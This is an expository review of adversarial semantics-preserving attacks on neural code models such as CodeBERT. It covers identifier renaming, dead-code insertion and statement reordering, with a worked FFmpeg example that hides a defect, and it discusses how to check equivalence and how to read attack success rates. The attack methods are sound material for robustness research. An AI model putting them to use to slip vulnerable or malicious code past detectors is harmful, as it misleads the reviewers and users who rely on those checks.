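# Adversarial semantics-preserving attacks on neural code models

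## Code models, their tasks and a first example of an attack

A neural code model, or code model, is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a label, text or more code. Programmers use these models to look for security flaws, find duplicated code, and write comments and programs. An adversarial semantics-preserving attack searches for a rewritten version of a program that behaves the same as the original on every input but causes the model under attack, called the target model, to give a wrong answer. Often the rewrite only renames a few variables. If the model answered correctly on the original program and answers wrongly on the rewritten one, the rewritten program is called an adversarial example.

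Names can have this effect because they are part of the model's input. A tokenizer splits the program's text into tokens, which are keywords, operators, numbers and names or pieces of names, and the network turns each token into a vector of numbers. The network processes identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, parameters, functions and types, in the same way as other tokens. A compiler needs a local variable's name only to tell that variable apart from others, but a neural network can also treat the name as evidence of what the code does. In ordinary code, the name is usually good evidence.

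### Four tasks and their data

Research on attacks keeps returning to four tasks. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, put all four into one benchmark with baseline models.

| Task | Input | Output | Usual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (vulnerability) detection | One function | A label: defective or not | Devign, Juliet |
| Clone detection | Two pieces of code | A label: same behaviour or not | BigCloneBench |
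| Code summarization | One function | A short description in English | CodeSearchNet |
| Code generation | A description in English, often with surrounding code | New code | CONCODE |

Results in defect detection depend heavily on the data. In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) built their dataset from real C projects. They searched the projects' histories for commits (recorded changes) whose messages contained security-related words, sorted these by hand according to whether they fixed a vulnerability, and took each function as it stood before the change. The version in CodeXGLUE has 27,318 functions from QEMU, a machine emulator, and FFmpeg, a library for audio and video. After training on it, CodeBERT labelled 62.08% of the test functions correctly in Lu and colleagues' experiment. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, about 45% of the functions from these two projects are vulnerable,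 so labelling every function "not vulnerable" would be correct about 55% of the time.

Juliet is a suite of small artificial test programs with known weaknesses, together with repaired versions. Zhou and colleagues criticise artificial data of this general kind as far simpler than real code, and note that some of it contains the words "good" or "bad" inside the programs, where a model could read off the label. Models can score much higher on test suites than on Devign. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained CodeBERT on the OWASP Benchmark, a Java suite for testing vulnerability detectors, and measured an accuracy of 98.70%.

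BigCloneBench holds more than six million pairs of Java fragments that do the same job, called clones, and 260,000 pairs that do not, across ten kinds of functionality. The filtered version in CodeXGLUE has about 1.7 million pairs built from only 9,134 fragments, so the same fragments appear in many pairs. On this version, CodeBERT reaches 96.5 out of 100 on F1, a score that reflects both missed clones and false alarms.

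*CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) describes how the data for summarization were collected. A program scraped open-source repositories and paired each function with its documentation. The model reads the function, and the first paragraph of the documentation serves as the reference answer. Experimenters score the model's summary with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences it shares with that paragraph. For code generation, the CONCODE dataset supplies a comment and the rest of a Java class, and the model has to write the missing method. The best baseline in CodeXGLUE reproduced the original method exactly in 20.10% of cases.

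### Older target models and prompted models

Much of the published evidence concerns models that are small by present standards. According to Du and colleagues, CodeBERT was the one researchers had studied most by 2023. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an encoder with 125 million parameters that processes the whole input at once and returns a vector for each token, plus one that summarises the input. The model was trained on two tasks. In the first, it predicted hidden tokens, 15% of the total, in functions paired with their documentation. In the second, a simpler model replaced some tokens with plausible alternatives, and CodeBERT had to decide whether each token was the original. The training data contained 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages.

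CodeBERT can predict whether code is defective only after fine-tuning, in which a developer attaches a small classifier to the model's summary vector and continues training on labelled examples. Lu and colleagues used a two-layer network that turns the vector into a probability. A defect prediction attributed to CodeBERT therefore always comes from a copy that somebody fine-tuned for that task on a particular dataset.

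CodeGPT, which Lu and colleagues trained themselves, is a decoder with 124 million parameters. It predicts each token from the tokens before it, which makes it suited to completion and generation. CodeT5 combines an encoder, which processes the input, with a decoder, which generates the output. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) lists four training tasks for CodeT5, two of which concern identifiers. The model learns to mark which tokens are identifiers and to recover all the identifiers in a code segment after they have been masked. *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) credits the recovery task with helping the model better capture how parts of the code relate. This task also trains the model to tie names closely to the code around them, which an attacker can exploit by changing the names.

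Today's language models take their task from a written instruction, called a prompt. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers general models, such as the GPT and Claude series, and models specialised in code, such as StarCoder and QwenCoder. A single such model can attempt all four tasks without a separate classifier for each. It answers in free text, and the user may never see a probability. The survey also reports that scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, rose from single digits to more than 95%. Results on CodeBERT date from around 2020 to 2023, and only new experiments can show how far they hold for prompted models.

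### A renamed C function

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of an attack on CodeBERT. The example uses a function from FFmpeg that prepares a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The parameter `nbits` sets the length of the transform, and `inverse` sets its direction.

| Original line | After the attack | What the line does |
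|---|---|---|
| `FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)` | `FFTContext *av_fft_init(int mp3, int CPUArchState)` | Declares the function and its two parameters |
| `FFTContext *s = av_malloc(sizeof(*s));` | Unchanged | Reserves memory for the settings, `s` |
| `if (s && ff_fft_init(s, nbits, inverse))` | `if (s && ff_fft_init(s, mp3, CPUArchState))` | Fills in the settings and tests for failure |
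| `av_freep(&s);` | Unchanged | After a failure, releases the memory |
| `return s;` | Unchanged | Returns the settings to the caller |

CodeBERT correctly labels the original function as defective, but labels it as not defective after the renaming. Both versions pass the same two values to the same routine in the same order. Because C callers supply arguments by position, no other part of FFmpeg would need to change.

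The defect is probably the one that George (2013), in *lavc/avfft*, repaired in this same function. He replaced `av_malloc` with `av_mallocz`, which fills the reserved memory with zeros, to prevent an "invalid free" when initialisation fails. Without the zeros, the clean-up code may treat leftover bytes as addresses and try to release memory that was never reserved. Devign takes its vulnerable functions from the version before a fix, so the label probably came from this commit. Han and colleagues give a different explanation, that the function may return a dangling pointer, the address of memory that the program has already released. *Function av_freep* on docs.rs contradicts this, because it describes `av_freep` as releasing the memory and also setting the pointer to NULL, the value for "no address". The renaming leaves the defect in place under either explanation.

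The example needs some caution because CodeBERT's accuracy in this experiment was 61.86%. Its correct answer on the original function may have been little better than a lucky guess, and a small change is enough to flip a prediction close to the border between two labels. Still, such errors are not rare, since three published attacks misled the same undefended model in 36% to 47% of attempts.

### Why code differs from images

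Adversarial examples first became prominent in image recognition. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) explains that an attacker there slightly changes the brightness of each pixel. The attacker chooses the direction of the change using the model's gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. A person may see no difference between the original picture and the altered one.

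Code is discrete, so there is no name a thousandth of the way from `nbits` to `mp3`. Every edit replaces one symbol with another, and anyone who compares the two versions can see it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. George's repair changed what the program does by adding a single letter, while the attack replaced two whole names without changing the program's behaviour. Han and colleagues show this with another short C function. Changing scattered characters leaves text that no compiler accepts, but consistently renaming all four identifiers leaves a function that compiles. An attacker could rename every variable in a long file, altering much of its text, without affecting its behaviour.

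A limit on the amount of change cannot define an attack on code, though it works tolerably for pixels. Du and colleagues set three conditions for an adversarial example in a classification task: the model's answer changes from right to wrong, the code still obeys the syntax of its language, and it does exactly what the original did. The last condition is hard to establish. Yefet and colleagues used only two rewrites, which they considered safe without any analysis of the program. They renamed variables and inserted dead code, which does not affect the result. They left out others, such as swapping independent statements, because an attacker must first prove that the statements are independent.

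Renaming variables alone can produce too many versions of a function to try them all. If each of ten variables has a candidate pool (the set of permitted replacement names) of 100 names, the function has up to 100^10, or 10^20, renamed versions. The attacker therefore has to search selectively, and the search method depends on what information the attacker can get from the model.

### What the attacker can see and wants to achieve

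In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the target model's gradients, which normally means having a copy of the model. Yefet and colleagues use these gradients to pick the replacement name that should push the prediction furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and learns by sending queries, or single calls to the model.

Black-box attackers differ in how much feedback they get from the model. With score feedback, the model returns a probability for each label. If a trial renaming lowers the probability of "defective" from 0.90 to 0.70, the attacker knows the new name is worth keeping, even though the label has not changed yet. WIR-Random, one of the attacks in Du and colleagues' comparison, replaces each identifier in turn with the placeholder "UNK", ranks the identifiers by how much the probabilities change, and starts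 with the most influential. With output-only feedback, the attacker receives just the label or the generated text. Most trial renamings leave this output unchanged, so they give hardly any guidance.

An attacker who can query a model but cannot compute its gradients can sometimes still use a gradient-based attack. In the method Yefet and colleagues describe, the attacker queries the target model for labels, trains an imitation model on them, uses the imitation's gradients to create adversarial programs, and tries those programs on the target. An attack built against one model and used on another is called a transfer attack.

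Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Yefet and colleagues ran targeted attacks on code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. For a Java method that sorts an array, code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made it predict `contains` with 99.97% probability, and adding an unused variable `upperhexdigits` to the original method made it predict `escape` with 100% probability. Across their experiments on three model designs, targeted attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time and untargeted ones up to 94%. In defect detection, the two goals are the same for any single function, because there is only one wrong label.

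### Measuring a model and modelling an adversary

Some researchers attack a model to find out whether its answers depend on what a program does or on surface cues such as names. They can use gradients, unlimited queries and absurd names, because any equivalent program that changes the answer is evidence that the model relies on surface cues. They don't even need to search for such a program. When Lu and colleagues replaced the function and variable names in Python code with placeholders, CodeBERT's score for finding the function that matches an English query fell from 0.869 to 0.507, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first.

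Part of that drop is not the model's fault, because names show what the programmer intended, and a human would also search less well without them. This kind of measurement needs a task whose correct answer stays the same after the rewrite. Whether a function frees memory incorrectly does not depend on its variable names, but what counts as a good summary of it might. Du and colleagues cite the objection that a function with very different names should receive a different summary.

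Yefet and colleagues imagine a developer who attacks a code model to disguise malicious code as benign, slip a bug past a detector into an open-source project, or raise a library's rank in code search results. In one of their C# examples, renaming a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made a model choose the wrong field in a different method. The code still compiled, so anyone who accepted the model's choice would have introduced a real bug.

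Someone trying to hide a flaw from a code model faces limits that researchers can ignore in a laboratory. Du and colleagues argue that attackers can typically reach a model only through its public interface, that a large number of queries would arouse suspicion, and that developers can easily notice low-quality rewrites. A reviewer might well question a meaningless name like `scsqbhj`. The attacker also gains only when the label changes from "defective" to "not defective", but Han and colleagues report a success rate that counts errors in both directions.

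In other ways, the adversary has more freedom than the experimenter. Someone writing malicious code only has to keep the harmful part working and can change the rest, so the code doesn't need to be strictly equivalent to an original. The adversary can also prepare many programs and submit the one that gets past the model. A low average success rate on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A high rate also doesn't prove that an attack is dangerous if it required thousands of queries and identifier names that no reviewer would accept.

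## When two programs count as equivalent, and how this is checked

Every success rate for an attack on a code model depends on the rewritten program still doing what the original did. If the rewrite changed the program's behavior, the model's new answer may be correct.

### What equivalence means

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, gives a strict definition of equivalence. Two programs are observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, such as printing text or writing to a file, and either both halt or both run forever. How they compute the result doesn't matter. For example, mergesort and insertion sort implement the same mapping from inputs to outputs, although they work differently and insertion sort is much slower on long lists (Maveli,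 Vergari and Cohen, 2024, *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*).

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A short example shows why:

```python
def p():
    return 0

def q():
    r()
    return 0
```

Let `r` be any program that takes no input, prints nothing and raises no exceptions. Then `p` and `q` are equivalent exactly when `r` halts. A general test for equivalence would therefore also determine whether any such program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Auto-SPT* that nobody can build a perfect clone detector, because it would have to decide equivalence.

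An attacker has an easier problem than this, because the proof concerns arbitrary pairs of programs, whereas the attacker makes the second program from the first by a known rule. For some rules, a single proof can show that the result is always equivalent to the original.

### Checks from parsing to proof

Researchers rely on several checks, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it can miss |
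|---|---|---|
| The code parses | A missing bracket | A variable that nobody declared |
| The code compiles | An undeclared variable in C | A new name that now refers to a different variable |
| Names keep their scope and binding | A renaming that mixes up two variables | Two statements in the wrong order |
| Tests give the same outcomes | Any difference that a test triggers | A difference on an untested input |
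| A proof covers the rewrite | Any difference, within the proof's assumptions | Code that violates those assumptions |

A name's scope is the part of the program where it is valid, and its binding is the variable or function it refers to there. For local variables in C, checking scope and binding comes close to proving equivalence. Suppose an attacker replaces every occurrence of a local variable with a name that appears nowhere else in the file or its headers. Each occurrence still refers to the same declaration, so the two versions read and write the same memory at every step and, by induction, behave alike however long they run. The proof assumes that the program's behavior does not depend on its names. Even C has a small exception, because a failed `assert` prints the text of its condition, including any variable names.

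Much published work uses only weaker checks. *NatGVD* (2025), which describes an attack on vulnerability detectors, reports that Clang, a C compiler, successfully compiled every transformed file from Devign. Two of its authors then compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. Even if they missed nothing, the error rate across all the transformed files could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

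Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent was not a reliable alternative in 2024. Maveli and colleagues built a benchmark of Python pairs in which some edits preserve behaviour and others change it, often by a single operator, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. They scored eight open models by average precision, where 100 is perfect. CodeLlama 13B reached 70.85, but the other seven scored between 33.91 and 50.75, below the 55.25 of ChrF, a measure that only compares strings of characters. These models are old now, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

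### Rewrites that look safe

Renaming a local variable can go wrong when the new name is already in use:

```c
int limit = 100;

int over(int n) {
    int x = n - 1;
    return x > limit;
}
```

If an attacker renames `x` to `limit`, the last line becomes `return limit > limit;`, and both uses of `limit` refer to the renamed local variable. This is called capture. The code still compiles, but `over(200)` now returns 0 instead of 1. Mahmud and colleagues avoid capture by rejecting any new name that already appears in the module.

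Parameters are riskier in Python than in C, because a Python caller may pass an argument by name:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height

area(width=3, height=4)
```

If the attacker changes `width` to `w` inside the function, this call raises an exception. The call may be in another file or another company's code, where no analysis of the function will find it. Mahmud and colleagues therefore never rename parameters.

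Python programs can also inspect themselves through reflection. A function that ends with `return locals()` returns a dictionary of its local variables, with their names as keys. Renaming a variable changes that dictionary, and so does adding an unused one. Mahmud and colleagues do not insert dead assignments into functions that use `locals()` or similar tools. Reflection also applies to classes. If a framework turns each method of a class into a menu command, adding a dead method adds a command to the menu, even though the method's body never runs.

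Reordering statements requires knowing which of them affect each other, and names alone don't always reveal this:

```c
puts(name);
free(buffer);
```

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Strike, an attack that has a language model reorder statements. Strike rejects a new order if it reverses an apparent dependency, where one statement sets a variable that the other uses. Suppose a correct function prints a string through one pointer and then frees the same memory through another. Swapping the two statements introduces a vulnerability, because the function now prints memory it has already freed. Neither statement sets a variable, so the swap would pass Strike's filter. The remaining safeguard is the prompt, which asks the language model to move only independent statements.

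Swapping the two sides of an expression has the same problem on a smaller scale. Python evaluates `next_id() < limit()` from left to right, so rewriting it as `limit() > next_id()` calls the functions in the opposite order. If both functions read from the same file, the result can change. In their rule for this rewrite, Mahmud and colleagues exclude chained comparisons but do not mention function calls. They are stricter about addition, which can be reversed for numbers but not for strings or lists. They swap the operands only when a type-inference tool can establish that both have a suitable type.

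Loop conversions can affect whether a program halts. Maveli and colleagues turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop by moving the step that advances the counter into the body. Applied carelessly, this recipe fails on a loop like the following:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

If `i++` moves to the end of a `while` body, `continue` skips it, and the program loops forever at the first negative number.

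Dead code can change a program's memory use and running time, so whether it preserves equivalence depends on whether these count as observable behavior. For example, an attacker might add an unused array, `char pad[4096];`, to a recursive function that counts the items in a linked list. If the compiler doesn't remove the array, each call takes another 4,096 bytes of the stack, the memory reserved for function calls. A list of about 2,000 items would then use up 8 megabytes, a common limit, and the program would crash where the original did not. An inserted loop can likewise make a server miss a deadline. The definition by Mahmud and colleagues does not cover running time or memory. Ignoring them is reasonable for most tasks, but not for a model that looks for timing leaks, which let an attacker learn a secret from how long a program takes.

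### Substituting single tokens

Some attacks don't aim for equivalence. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) attacks models that translate, repair or summarize code. It masks an influential token, uses CodeBERT to predict likely replacements, and keeps those of the same class as the original token, such as identifier or keyword. A replacement may contain one operator more or fewer, counting brackets and semicolons as operators, which Jha and Reddy compare to a typing error. The altered code must also stay similar to the original by a numerical measure, and the attack may change up to 40% of the tokens.

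None of these conditions concerns what the program does. The attack replaces tokens one position at a time and doesn't require a variable's other occurrences to change too. In one of Jha and Reddy's C# examples, the parameter `byte b` becomes `bytes b`. This parses, but C# has no built-in type called `bytes`, so the code won't compile unless that type is defined elsewhere. Other outputs don't parse. Three annotators checked a sample and judged the syntax correct in 70% of cases for C#, 60% for Java and 76.19% for Python.

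Jha and Reddy do not claim that their altered programs are equivalent to the originals. They argue that these models work mainly from the names and comments that people read, so an attack should leave a human reader's understanding intact. Annotators rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 for how understandable it was. The attack is a fair test of whether a model copes with the typing errors that real code contains while someone is writing it. But most of the altered programs are not adversarial examples as defined here, and the attack's success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that preserve behaviour. If an edit changes what the program does, a translation model that correctly reproduces the change loses points, because the reference answer is still a translation of the original program.

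### An audit of published transformations

Even attacks described as semantics-preserving can change what a program does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications with 94 transformations that their creators described as semantics-preserving. Of the 19 publications that had released code, four offered several transformations for C or C++ (NatGen, CodeImitator, LimitsOfML4Vuln and RoPGen). Hort and colleagues ran the 39 transformations from these four on Devign functions and inspected the results by hand. Of the 39, 23 had changed what a function does.

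The 59% is the share of transformations rejected, not the share of rewritten functions that were broken. Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation as soon as they found an incorrect result, so a rejected one may work on most functions. They also examined the transformations rather than the adversarial examples behind any published success rate. The 16 transformations they kept have not been proven correct. Where the inspectors saw 20 correct results and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

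Some rewrites in their catalogue look doubtful even before any code is run. Five publications add print statements, which changes the program's output unless the statement never runs. Two add checks on a function's inputs. In vulnerability detection, a missing input check may be the flaw the model is supposed to find, so adding the check could fix it.

When Hort and colleagues applied the remaining 16 correct transformations to the Devign test set, two fine-tuned vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, still changed their predictions in 49% of cases. The models are therefore sensitive to correct rewrites, but the measured size of this weakness is uncertain when nobody has checked that the rewrites preserve the program's behavior.

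### Validation by test suites

Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 Python transformations before using them on coding agents. They used three projects with large test suites: SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests); sqlfluff, which checks the style of database queries (10,060 tests); and xarray, which handles labelled tables of numbers (19,917 tests). They applied one transformation at a time, everywhere in the project that its rules allowed, and compared each test's result with its result on the original code. No test result changed under any of the 14 transformations.

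Each transformation changed every eligible place, so even a fairly rare mistake had many chances to show up. But the tests can reveal only differences in code that they run, and Mahmud and colleagues say that the result is not a proof. They also did not rerun this check on the variants they later gave to agents, each of which combines several transformations. They argue that these variants are still equivalent to the original because equivalence is transitive. That argument requires every transformation to be correct on code that another has already rewritten, and the tests covered only transformations of the original code. To guard against such errors, they skip any place where they cannot establish from the code that a rewrite is safe.

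### Auto-SPT

Hooda and colleagues let a language model invent the transformations and use tests to filter out the failures. In their system, Auto-SPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads five Python programs at a time and proposes a transformation that would apply to all of them. It then writes several programs that carry out the transformation. To choose among these, Hooda and colleagues run each candidate *T* on *n* = 1,000 solutions to programming-contest problems and compute a score:

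*R*(*T*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *A*(*x*, *T*(*x*)) × *L*(*x*, *T*(*x*))

*A* is 1 if the rewritten program passes the unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. *L* is the distance a clone detector assigns to the original and rewritten programs, from 0 for a clone to 1 for unrelated code. The score therefore favours transformations that pass the tests and mislead the detector.

Of the 20 new transformations, the most widely usable changed 840 of 1,000 programs and left them passing their tests, while the least usable did so for 11. These counts don't show how many of the remaining programs a transformation broke and how many it left unchanged. Results for ordinary renaming give some indication of the errors. An earlier hand-written renamer succeeded on 989 programs and the one generated by Auto-SPT on 760, so the generated version broke or left unchanged at least 229 programs that a correct renamer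 can handle.

Such failures do little harm during an attack, because the search runs the tests after every step and discards programs that fail. Hooda and colleagues combined the new transformations in this way and raised the average distance reported by a fine-tuned CodeBERT to 0.947, compared with 0.243 for a set of hand-written transformations from earlier work. Some of that gain could be spurious, because the search looks for programs that pass the tests but that the detector scores as far from the original as possible. These may include programs that behave differently on an untested input, in which case rejecting the pair would be correct.

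### Strike's static checks and runs

Duan and colleagues report the most detailed checks of an attack's own output. Their attack, Strike, combines renaming with three kinds of structural rewrite written by a language model. An automated checker compares the final code with the original for each kind of rewrite. Inserted code must not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere. A rewritten control structure must keep its conditions, body and side effects. Reordered code must contain the same statements and preserve apparent dependencies. A renaming must be consistent within its scope and must not cause a name collision or variable capture. If the comparison is inconclusive, the rewrite counts as unverified.

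| Rewrite | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Replacing a control structure | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming identifiers | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Renaming is the safest transformation and changing control structures is the riskiest, as the hazards above suggest. Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the rewritten program passes every check that applies to it.

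Code could be run only for vulnerability detection, because that task used Juliet, whose test programs are complete enough to compile. The clone detection and summarization data consist of isolated fragments. In each Juliet program, only the function under attack was replaced with its rewritten version. The original and modified programs were both compiled with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors while a program runs. If the original was vulnerable, the modified program had to produce the same category of error. If the original was harmless, the modified program had to finish normally with the same output.

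About 88% of the eligible cases gave a usable result, and in 98.39% to 98.78% of these the rewritten program kept the original verdict. When only attacks that kept the verdict are counted, the success rate on CodeBERT falls from 98.82% to 97.57%. This small drop reflects programs that passed every static check but behaved differently when run. Running the programs is a limited test because it uses only the inputs supplied with each Juliet program.

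Duan and colleagues list 21,854 training, 2,732 validation and 2,732 test functions for Juliet. These add up to 27,318, exactly the size of the Devign dataset in CodeXGLUE, and Hort and colleagues give 2,732 as the size of Devign's test set. The accuracy of the undefended models, 63.62% to 65.23%, is also typical of Devign and low for artificial test programs. A table may simply be mislabelled, but anyone who relies on the execution results should first establish which functions they cover.

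### When equivalence does not settle the label

In clone detection, equivalence is enough to preserve the correct label. If two fragments behave the same and an attacker replaces one with an equivalent version, the two still behave the same.

Equivalence is harder to check for vulnerability detection, because the rewrite must also preserve the flaw. The C standard places no requirements on a program once it reads memory it has already released, so on the inputs that trigger such a flaw, the original program has no defined behaviour to preserve. Adding an unused variable may shift the contents of memory and make a crash disappear without removing the flaw. Duan and colleagues therefore compare the category of failure. This is a sensible substitute, but a rewrite that replaced one memory error with another of the same category would pass.

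The original label can also be wrong, because Devign labels a function according to the commit that changed it. If a fix alters three functions, all three are labelled "vulnerable", though only one may contain the flaw while the other two just needed adjusting. Suppose a detector classifies one of the harmless functions as vulnerable, then changes its answer after a renaming. The experiment records a successful attack, even though the new answer is correct. Equivalence guarantees only that both versions should have the same label, so a changed prediction always reveals an inconsistency, even when the dataset's label is wrong.

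For summaries, even that guarantee fails. Jha and Reddy cite a 2014 eye-tracking study, which found that programmers summarizing code concentrate on function calls and on names that show the code's purpose, and skim over loops and conditions. Renaming `celsius` and `fahrenheit` to `a` and `b` in a function that converts temperatures doesn't change the numbers it computes, but a careful human might then describe it only as multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A model that gives this description is missing the same information as the human. It is clearly mistaken only if its new summary misdescribes what the code does, and comparing the summary with the original documentation cannot establish that.

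## What counts as a successful attack

To decide whether an equivalent rewrite that changes a model's output is a successful attack, the experimenter has to define which outputs are wrong, which inputs count and how many tries the attacker gets. The same experiment can have a success rate of 99%, 63% or less than 0.1%, depending only on the denominator.

### Attack success rate and its denominators

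*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which presents a renaming attack called ALERT, gives the usual formula for the attack success rate (ASR) on a classifier:

ASR = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *M*(*x*′) ≠ *M*(*x*)}| / |*X*|

*M*(*x*) is the model's label for program *x*, and *x*′ is the variant the attack produces. *X* contains only programs that the model labels correctly and that have at least one local variable to rename. Du and colleagues describe their ASR as a share of the snippets in a dataset, but they also skip programs the model gets wrong or that contain no identifiers.

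The success rate of Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, depends heavily on the denominator. CodeBERT correctly labels 1,742 of the 2,732 functions in their vulnerability test set, a clean accuracy of 63.76%. Strike changes the label on about 1,722 of those correctly labeled functions, which is about 99% of them but about 63% of the full test set. It sends CodeBERT an average of 1,505 queries per attacked function.

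| Denominator | Size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions first labelled correctly | 1,742 | 98.88% |
| All test functions | 2,732 | 63.0% |
| All queries, taking each as one variant | About 2.6 million | 0.07% |

The lowest figure is low because the search is designed to stop at its first success, so it can find at most one per function. The figure can help estimate how much effort the attack takes, but it is almost useless for judging the model's reliability.

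Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly both before and after the attack, combines the model's own errors with those the attack causes:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) = 0.6376 × 0.0112 ≈ 0.7%

About 20 of the 2,732 functions are left.

Some papers use similar names for different quantities. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) defines a "success rate" as the relative loss in summary quality multiplied by the share of generated examples that compile. If quality falls by 40% and 90% of the examples compile, the success rate is 36%, but this is not the percentage of examples on which the attack succeeded. The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) lists this measure alongside ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many conclusions about the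 safety of systems or the strength of attacks rest on comparing success rates that measure different things. Their main example is jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a language model to break its safety rules, but attacks on code models have the same problem.

Leaving out doubtful cases also changes the denominator. Duan and colleagues report a confirmed success rate of 97.57% for CodeBERT, but this covers only the 1,538 of 1,742 cases that they could check by running the program. The rate over all 1,742 cases would be 86% if none of the other 204 attacks was valid, and 98% if all of them were.

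Even a well-measured ASR reflects only the inputs on which one attack succeeded. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) compares its attack, CODA, with two others, ALERT and CARROT. CODA had the highest success rate on every dataset and model. Yet on average, CARROT alone succeeded on 7.48% of the inputs and ALERT alone on another 2.88%, so CODA missed at least 10% of inputs that had an adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured with a single attack is therefore an upper limit, because a different attack or a longer search may succeed on some of the remaining inputs.

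### High success rates on a weak classifier

A clean accuracy of 63.76% is low for a task with two labels, which matters when interpreting an ASR of 98.88%, because even a detector that has learned nothing would be expected to have an ASR near 100%. If a detector in effect flips a coin for each new text, an attacker who tries ten renamings of a correctly labelled function has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of finding one that gets the wrong label.

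CodeBERT has learned to recognise some of the functions, though. As a rough model, suppose it recognises a share *k* and guesses on the rest, with an even chance of being right. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.6376, so *k* is about 27.5%, or 752 functions, and the other 990 correct labels would be lucky guesses. Those guesses could explain over half of Strike's successes, but since only about 20 functions withstood the attack, Strike must also have changed the label on more than 700 functions that CodeBERT recognised.

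Robust accuracy can also be misleading. A detector that labels every function "not vulnerable" would never find a vulnerability. But because an attack can't change its answer, its ASR would be zero and its robust accuracy on Devign would be about 55%, far above CodeBERT's 0.7%.

Reporting results separately for each label avoids this problem. Before the attack, CodeBERT detected 905 vulnerable functions. Strike hid 99.23% of them, leaving about seven detected. It also made 98.50% of the 837 correctly labelled harmless functions appear vulnerable. Only the first figure matters to an attacker who wants to hide a flaw, but false alarms can also be useful to attackers. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that flood a detector with false positives to overwhelm the people who check its reports. The survey also found that studies of vulnerability detection report robustness only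 sporadically and mostly give only accuracy, F1 and similar scores.

The size of the dataset already suggested that these functions come from Devign and not from Juliet. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* strengthens this suspicion, because it reports exactly the same accuracy for CodeBERT on Devign, 63.76%. The calculations above hold for either dataset, but the choice of data can change an ASR enormously, as ALERT's results on CodeBERT show:

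| Attack and data | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT on Devign | 63.76% | 53.62% | 29.6% |
| ALERT on OWASP | 98.70% | 4.23% | 94.5% |
| MHM on OWASP | 98.70% | 57.12% | 42.3% |

The OWASP results come from Du and colleagues. The MHM attack tries randomly sampled names. The robust accuracies are derived from the other two columns and are slightly too low, because a renaming attack cannot change functions without suitable identifiers. ALERT's success rate is more than twelve times as high on Devign as on OWASP. ALERT on Devign and MHM on OWASP have similar success rates, but the model's robust accuracy is quite different in the two cases. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the clean accuracy and dataset are reported with it.

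### When a summary counts as wrong

A summary has no single correct label, so experimenters usually score it against the reference answer with BLEU. The version called BLEU-4 uses sequences of one to four words:

BLEU-4 = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the model's summary that also occur in the reference. *B* penalizes summaries shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. On this scale, CodeBERT averaged 18.75 for Java functions in Du and colleagues' experiment.

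Because the formula multiplies the four shares, a summary with no four-word sequence in common with the reference scores 0, however many single words match. Du and colleagues, and later Duan and colleagues, count an attack as successful when BLEU-4 falls to 0. Suppose that a function counts the items in a list and that the reference is "Returns the number of items in the list":

| Model's summary | Correct? | *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | BLEU-4 |
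|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the number of items in the list | Yes | 8/8, 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 | 100 |
| Return the count of items in this list | Yes | 5/8, 2/7, 1/6, 0/5 | 0 |
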